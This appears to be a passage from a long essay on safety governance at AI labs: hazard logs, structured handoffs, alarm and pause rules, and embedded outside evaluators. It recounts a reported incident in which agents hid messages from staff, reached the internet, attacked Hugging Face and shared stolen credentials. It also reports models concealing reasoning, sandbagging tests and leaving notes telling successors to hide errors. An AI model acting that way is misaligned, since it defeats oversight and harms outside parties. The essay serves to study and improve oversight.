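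That margin is only as reliable as the score. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites people who say some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Testing more often would not solve either problem, because the results would still be misleading.

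A stricter burden of proof would help. In a 2024 discussion of possible safety cases, Anthropic treated a model as having reached a dangerous capability level once developers could no longer rule it out. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August 2026. Mistakes under this approach mostly lead to unnecessary precautions, which are expensive but reversible.

Even this standard covers only abilities that someone has thought to set a threshold for, so a developer also needs precautions that do not depend on thresholds. Withholding live internet access from an agent, for example, makes many kinds of harm difficult, including some that nobody has anticipated.

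### Choosing questions and choosing precautions

Much of the conflict between research and discipline comes from treating the freedom to choose questions and the freedom to choose precautions as the same thing. Researchers need considerable freedom to choose their questions, because nobody can predict which odd idea will be valuable, but they have a much weaker claim to choose the precautions. If a precaution fails, people who never agreed to the experiment may be harmed, whereas a bad question wastes some of the company's time and computing power.

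Suppose pausing a suspicious run for a day costs a developer $1 million. If the run is out of control, letting it continue will cost the developer $10 million and outsiders $90 million. The developer should pause when the chance of a real problem is above 10% if it counts only its own losses, but above 1% if it counts everyone's. Between those thresholds, a rational researcher who considers only the company will let the run continue when it should be paused.

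Many precautions limit how scientists run an experiment but leave them free to choose what to study. A scientist who wants to know how agents divide up a large task can find out on a stored copy of the web, with a monitor running and another team able to stop the job. The scientist can also keep arguing that the sandbox rules are too strict, or not strict enough, while following them.

But precautions can also limit which questions researchers can study, even if nobody intends that. When secure computing space is scarce, whoever decides which projects move there first also decides what the company will learn that month. OpenAI made a good choice in moving safety work first, but that choice also affected which questions it could study first. A small team with an unpopular idea could wait so long for approval that its project ends without an official refusal. Reviewers should therefore have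 a deadline and give reasons for their decisions, so that researchers can change the design and try again.

Some questions cannot be studied separately from the risk they involve. To learn what happens when people train a much more capable model, researchers would have to create the hazard itself, and no safer experiment would give the full answer. OpenAI said in September that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems (Fortune, 2026). Researchers can propose such a training run, but the people responsible for its effects on outsiders should decide whether it goes ahead, and adequate precautions may not exist yet.

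Experiments on the live internet are an intermediate case. A stored copy of the web cannot show whether a real company would notice an agent probing its systems. A developer could ask some companies for permission and agree with them on which machines are off limits and when the test must stop. Security testers already work under agreements like this. Getting permission would take longer than opening a connection from the research network, and some companies would refuse. But the researcher could get an answer without experimenting on people who had no say in it.

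## Practices that carry hazard knowledge across the boundary

On July 5, 2026, the OpenAI leaders in charge of repairing a hijacked server did not know that agents had been using it to send each other messages, although on-call colleagues had worked this out eight days earlier. The leaders could have learned it from anyone who had been on duty both times, a shared log, a briefing between shifts, or a review before the evaluations restarted. These practices are ordinary and mostly take little time or money, but researchers have measured the effect of very few of them, and the best evidence comes from hospitals.

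### People who move with the model

A researcher who joins the product team for the weeks around a launch brings knowledge that nobody thought to write down, such as which results looked odd and which fixes researchers tried and abandoned. Product engineers can ask about these things when they matter. This practice is a smaller version of Google's 2012 arrangement, in which one team often took an idea from research to a running service.

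A visiting researcher needs some say over the launch, because one who can only advise is easy to overrule in a busy week. People who have spent a year on a model may also defend it when they should doubt it. Their knowledge is lost when they leave, as some may have been when OpenAI dismissed Korbak.

### A hazard log with named owners

A hazard log is a list of known and suspected hazards. Each entry records what someone saw and under what conditions, who is responsible for it, and what has to happen before anyone may close it. The most useful rule is that an owner stays responsible until another named person accepts the entry, so the hazard still has an owner during a handoff.

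England's health service applies this idea to software. Under two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, the company that makes a clinical system and the hospital that installs it each keep a hazard log. The hospital starts with the hazards the maker knows about and adds those that come from its own way of working. OpenAI and Microsoft could have benefited from a similar arrangement in 2023, when OpenAI knew the model behind the Bing chatbot and Microsoft knew the product.

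At OpenAI, a log entry from late May 2026 might have read: "Agents in training are leaving notes for each other in the package service. Keep open until they can no longer write there." The July 5 responders could have found it by searching for the service's name. For this to work, people have to be able to log a suspicion that nobody has yet measured.

Logs usually fail because they grow too long. If a log has 400 open entries, nobody will read them all before a launch, and a manager who is judged by the number of open entries will find reasons to close some. Someone has to rank the entries by severity and bring the worst to a meeting where people can still change the plan.

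### Readiness reviews

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers and edited by Betsy Beyer and colleagues, describes two such meetings. One is the production readiness review, in which the specialists who keep Google's services running examine a service before they agree to take it over. They ask, for instance, whether one update could affect too much of the system at once and whether failures that users notice will trigger an alert. The developers have good reason to answer carefully because they keep running the service themselves until the specialists accept it.

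Google also had launch coordination engineers, who worked through a checklist with each product team. One engineer took about 350 launches through it in three and a half years. The checklist tended to grow, so the engineers wanted a strong reason for every question, ideally an earlier launch that had gone badly. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval.

An AI developer could build its checklist the same way. Bing's first week would lead it to ask about sessions of 15 or more exchanges, the GPT-4o update would lead it to ask whether any tester disliked the model and why, and Claude's faults in 2025 would lead it to ask whether anyone had tested quality on the servers customers use.

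The book describes one company's experience and does not compare launches that had a review with launches that didn't. The review questions mostly concern reliability, so a chatbot that flatters everyone would pass them if it responded quickly and never crashed. According to the book, reviewing a finished service leaves little room to redesign it, which is why Google began involving its specialists earlier. For research work, the review should take place before a risky evaluation starts, and again before it restarts.

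### Structured verbal handoffs

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, so hospitals have had many chances to study how information gets lost. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested one remedy in a large study of nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. Junior doctors learned to organize each handoff around five elements, abbreviated I-PASS. The last column below is an invented adaptation for a new AI model.

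| Element | For a patient | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How serious the worst unresolved problem is |
| Patient summary | What led to admission, what has happened since, and the plan | What staff saw, in which tests and at which settings |
| Action list | What the next shift must do | Which tests remain, with names and dates |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may go wrong and how to respond | "If agents start exchanging messages, stop the run and call the alignment team" |
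| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | The product lead restates the hazard in their own words |

The last element is the best at exposing misunderstandings. For example, if a product lead replies "so it passed safety", the researcher can see what the briefing failed to convey.

Besides the list of initials, the program included a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play for doctors. Senior doctors also watched real handoffs and commented on them, and each hospital ran a publicity campaign with posters. The hospitals began in three waves between 2011 and 2013. Each collected data for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and then collected data for another six at the same time of year as before. In all, the researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions.

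| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Near misses and harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from care that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harmful events by 30%, or about one fewer such event for every 70 admissions. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient, so the improvement did not come from longer conversations.

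The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the program, so other improvements during those years could explain part of the drop. This is less likely because a national change on a single date would not have lined up with all three waves. Unpreventable harm also barely changed, as one would expect if patients were about as sick as before and staff recorded events in much the same way.

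Other details give more reason for caution. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the program had started. Two doctors who did not know classified each suspected event as harm, a lesser error or neither, but at first they agreed only 70% of the time. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero, and such a complete drop may mean that staff had begun recording or sorting them differently. Medication errors, the largest category, did not change significantly. One hospital with a very high initial rate contributed a lot to the result. Without it, the overall drop would be about 17%, by simple division.

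The study also offers the best evidence for a common objection to all these practices, that people fill in forms without thinking. Written handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, and at one of the others they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which may have been chance. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, that electronic handoffs in orthopedic surgery were still better after 18 months on eight of nine measures, but the rates of readmission and several complications did not change significantly. They reviewed only 705 handoffs, and some of these complications are uncommon, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a complete form is still weak evidence that patients are safer.

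Sustaining the habit is another problem. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a study by hospital residents, calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS, though it cites a 2016 study in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Most of this research also concerns trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* questions whether experienced doctors would keep using the method. Senior AI researchers might be at least as reluctant.

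AI developers would have trouble repeating the study at the point of release, because ten launches a year are too few to detect a 23% change. On-call engineers hand over to each other far more often. An observer could listen to some of these handovers and check whether the incoming engineer can name the open problems, which would at least measure whether the engineer received the information.

### Shared channels and the authority to stop

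In a shared incident channel, anyone can report something odd and people from every team can see it. It is faster than a log and needs no form, so it suits observations that nobody yet understands. OpenAI's staff set up a Slack channel about sycophancy before the 2025 GPT-4o update, according to three employees, but the company could decide to release the update without answering anything raised there. A channel needs someone on duty who reads it, moves each serious report into the log and finds an owner for it.

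OpenAI's agents built a good example of such a channel. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, they developed a protocol on their second message board for sorting messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts between agents. An agent that found a password posted it where hundreds of others could use it. Meanwhile, different groups of OpenAI's staff each knew only part of what had happened.

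Knowledge also has to reach someone who can act on it. At the NUMMI car plant, a worker who saw a defect could pull a cord to call for help, and if nobody solved the problem in time, the line stopped. The worker did not have to prove the defect was serious. An engineer who needs a director's permission to stop a training run will usually wait for better evidence before asking.

Authority to stop a model or evaluation is of little use without a working way to do so and a list of what is running. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, but they later found another version of the model with little traffic and shut it down on July 29. Carrying out a clear decision to stop therefore took nine days. OpenAI has since been building tools that can find and halt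 evaluations across the company by type of agent or task.

### OpenAI's alarm rules

Since the incident, OpenAI has connected its monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions, to a system that alerts security and research staff. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

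The rule changes what responders have to decide. On June 27 they correctly identified the agents' activity, then judged that the evaluation could continue. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. The weak point is that "false" can be interpreted loosely. A tired engineer might dismiss an alert because network scanning is normal in a hacking test, which would be the same judgment responders made on June 27.

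If an alert takes the full 30 minutes to arrive and the teams take another 30 to decide, an hour passes before anyone pauses the run. On July 11, agents uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face and were sharing Hugging Face's live credentials with each other 29 minutes later, so an alarm triggered by the upload could have come too late. But agents had reached the internet more than three days earlier, when an hour's delay would have done much less damage. The rules therefore depend on monitors that respond to early steps, when the behavior still looks minor and false alarms are more common.

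People who get too many false alarms stop taking warnings seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a monitor checks 50,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000. That makes 50 false alerts a day, and a team that spent 30 minutes on each would have no time for anything else. If a real emergency happens once a week, staff will see 350 false alerts for every true one. With an error rate of one in 50,000, they would see one false alert a day and could investigate it properly.

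When the default is to pause, each false alarm may interrupt someone's research, so researchers will press for a less sensitive monitor, sometimes with good reason. The people who set its sensitivity should know how many real problems each proposed setting would miss, and researchers who only want fewer interruptions should not make that choice alone.

OpenAI also plans to spell out who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve restarts matters because the July 7 restart gave the agents their chance to attack Hugging Face. Requiring the person who approves a restart to consult both security and alignment staff would force the two groups to compare what they know.

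So far there is little public evidence that the rules work. Staff began reviewing the September breach well within the target, but OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have caught the July agents in time is a judgment made in hindsight.

Unannounced drills would be more convincing. Staff could have a harmless program imitate an escaping agent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record how long the pause took. OpenAI says it is adding automated tests of its controls, but a drill would also test whether the engineer who gets the page is willing to interrupt a colleague's experiment. The company would need many drills, because even twenty successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

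Staff could also search old records for serious misbehavior that no alert caught, and count how many pauses turned out to be unnecessary. Finding no unnecessary pauses would be worrying, because it would suggest that people were waiting for certainty before they paused anything. Outsiders have also begun some testing. According to the announcement quoted by thezvi, METR recently helped OpenAI stress-test a monitor, and the two have provisionally agreed on another exercise.

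### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Outsiders had mostly tested finished models just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including how a company responds to worrying behavior. An evaluator who could read several teams' records in June might have connected information that OpenAI's staff held separately.

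Outside reviewers also worked under tight restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

Anthropic acted on its promise first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff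 to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

An early result came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one CNA described. It said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR published a table of the important evidence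 it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they cannot check the reasoning, and safety staff at other companies cannot learn much from the redacted evidence.

OpenAI named its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
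|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
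| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

Access during training matters for the kind of behavior Apollo studies. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who saw only the released model might never come across those notes.

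Apollo cannot publish what it learns in its approved conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team saw agents passing messages in May, Apollo could look for the messages in the logs it can access or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers could not tell whether the missing fact was trivial.

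OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's September pledge. That conclusion seems right because Apollo can see much less than an employee can, though the pilot may still lead to something better.

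Evaluators can also depend too much on the company they review. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the first evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter against other significant business ties of this kind. thezvi thought Goodfire's role at OpenAI looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. These ties give both evaluators a reason to avoid harsh findings, though they don't prove that either will be lenient.

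A nonprofit evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer, which may deny it access the next year if it publishes an embarrassing report. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Until a law gives AI evaluators similar standing, it would help to give them fixed terms that the developer cannot cut short and to pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

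Evaluators also can't pause a training run. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the whole effort may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions. A developer could commit to answering each serious finding in writing, with a named owner and a date, and to recording the finding in the same log as hazards its own staff have found.

Much of what an evaluator learns will come from people who choose to talk. Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. If Balesni is right about his former colleagues' fear, evaluators will learn mainly what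 is in the logs, and they will have to know what to search for.
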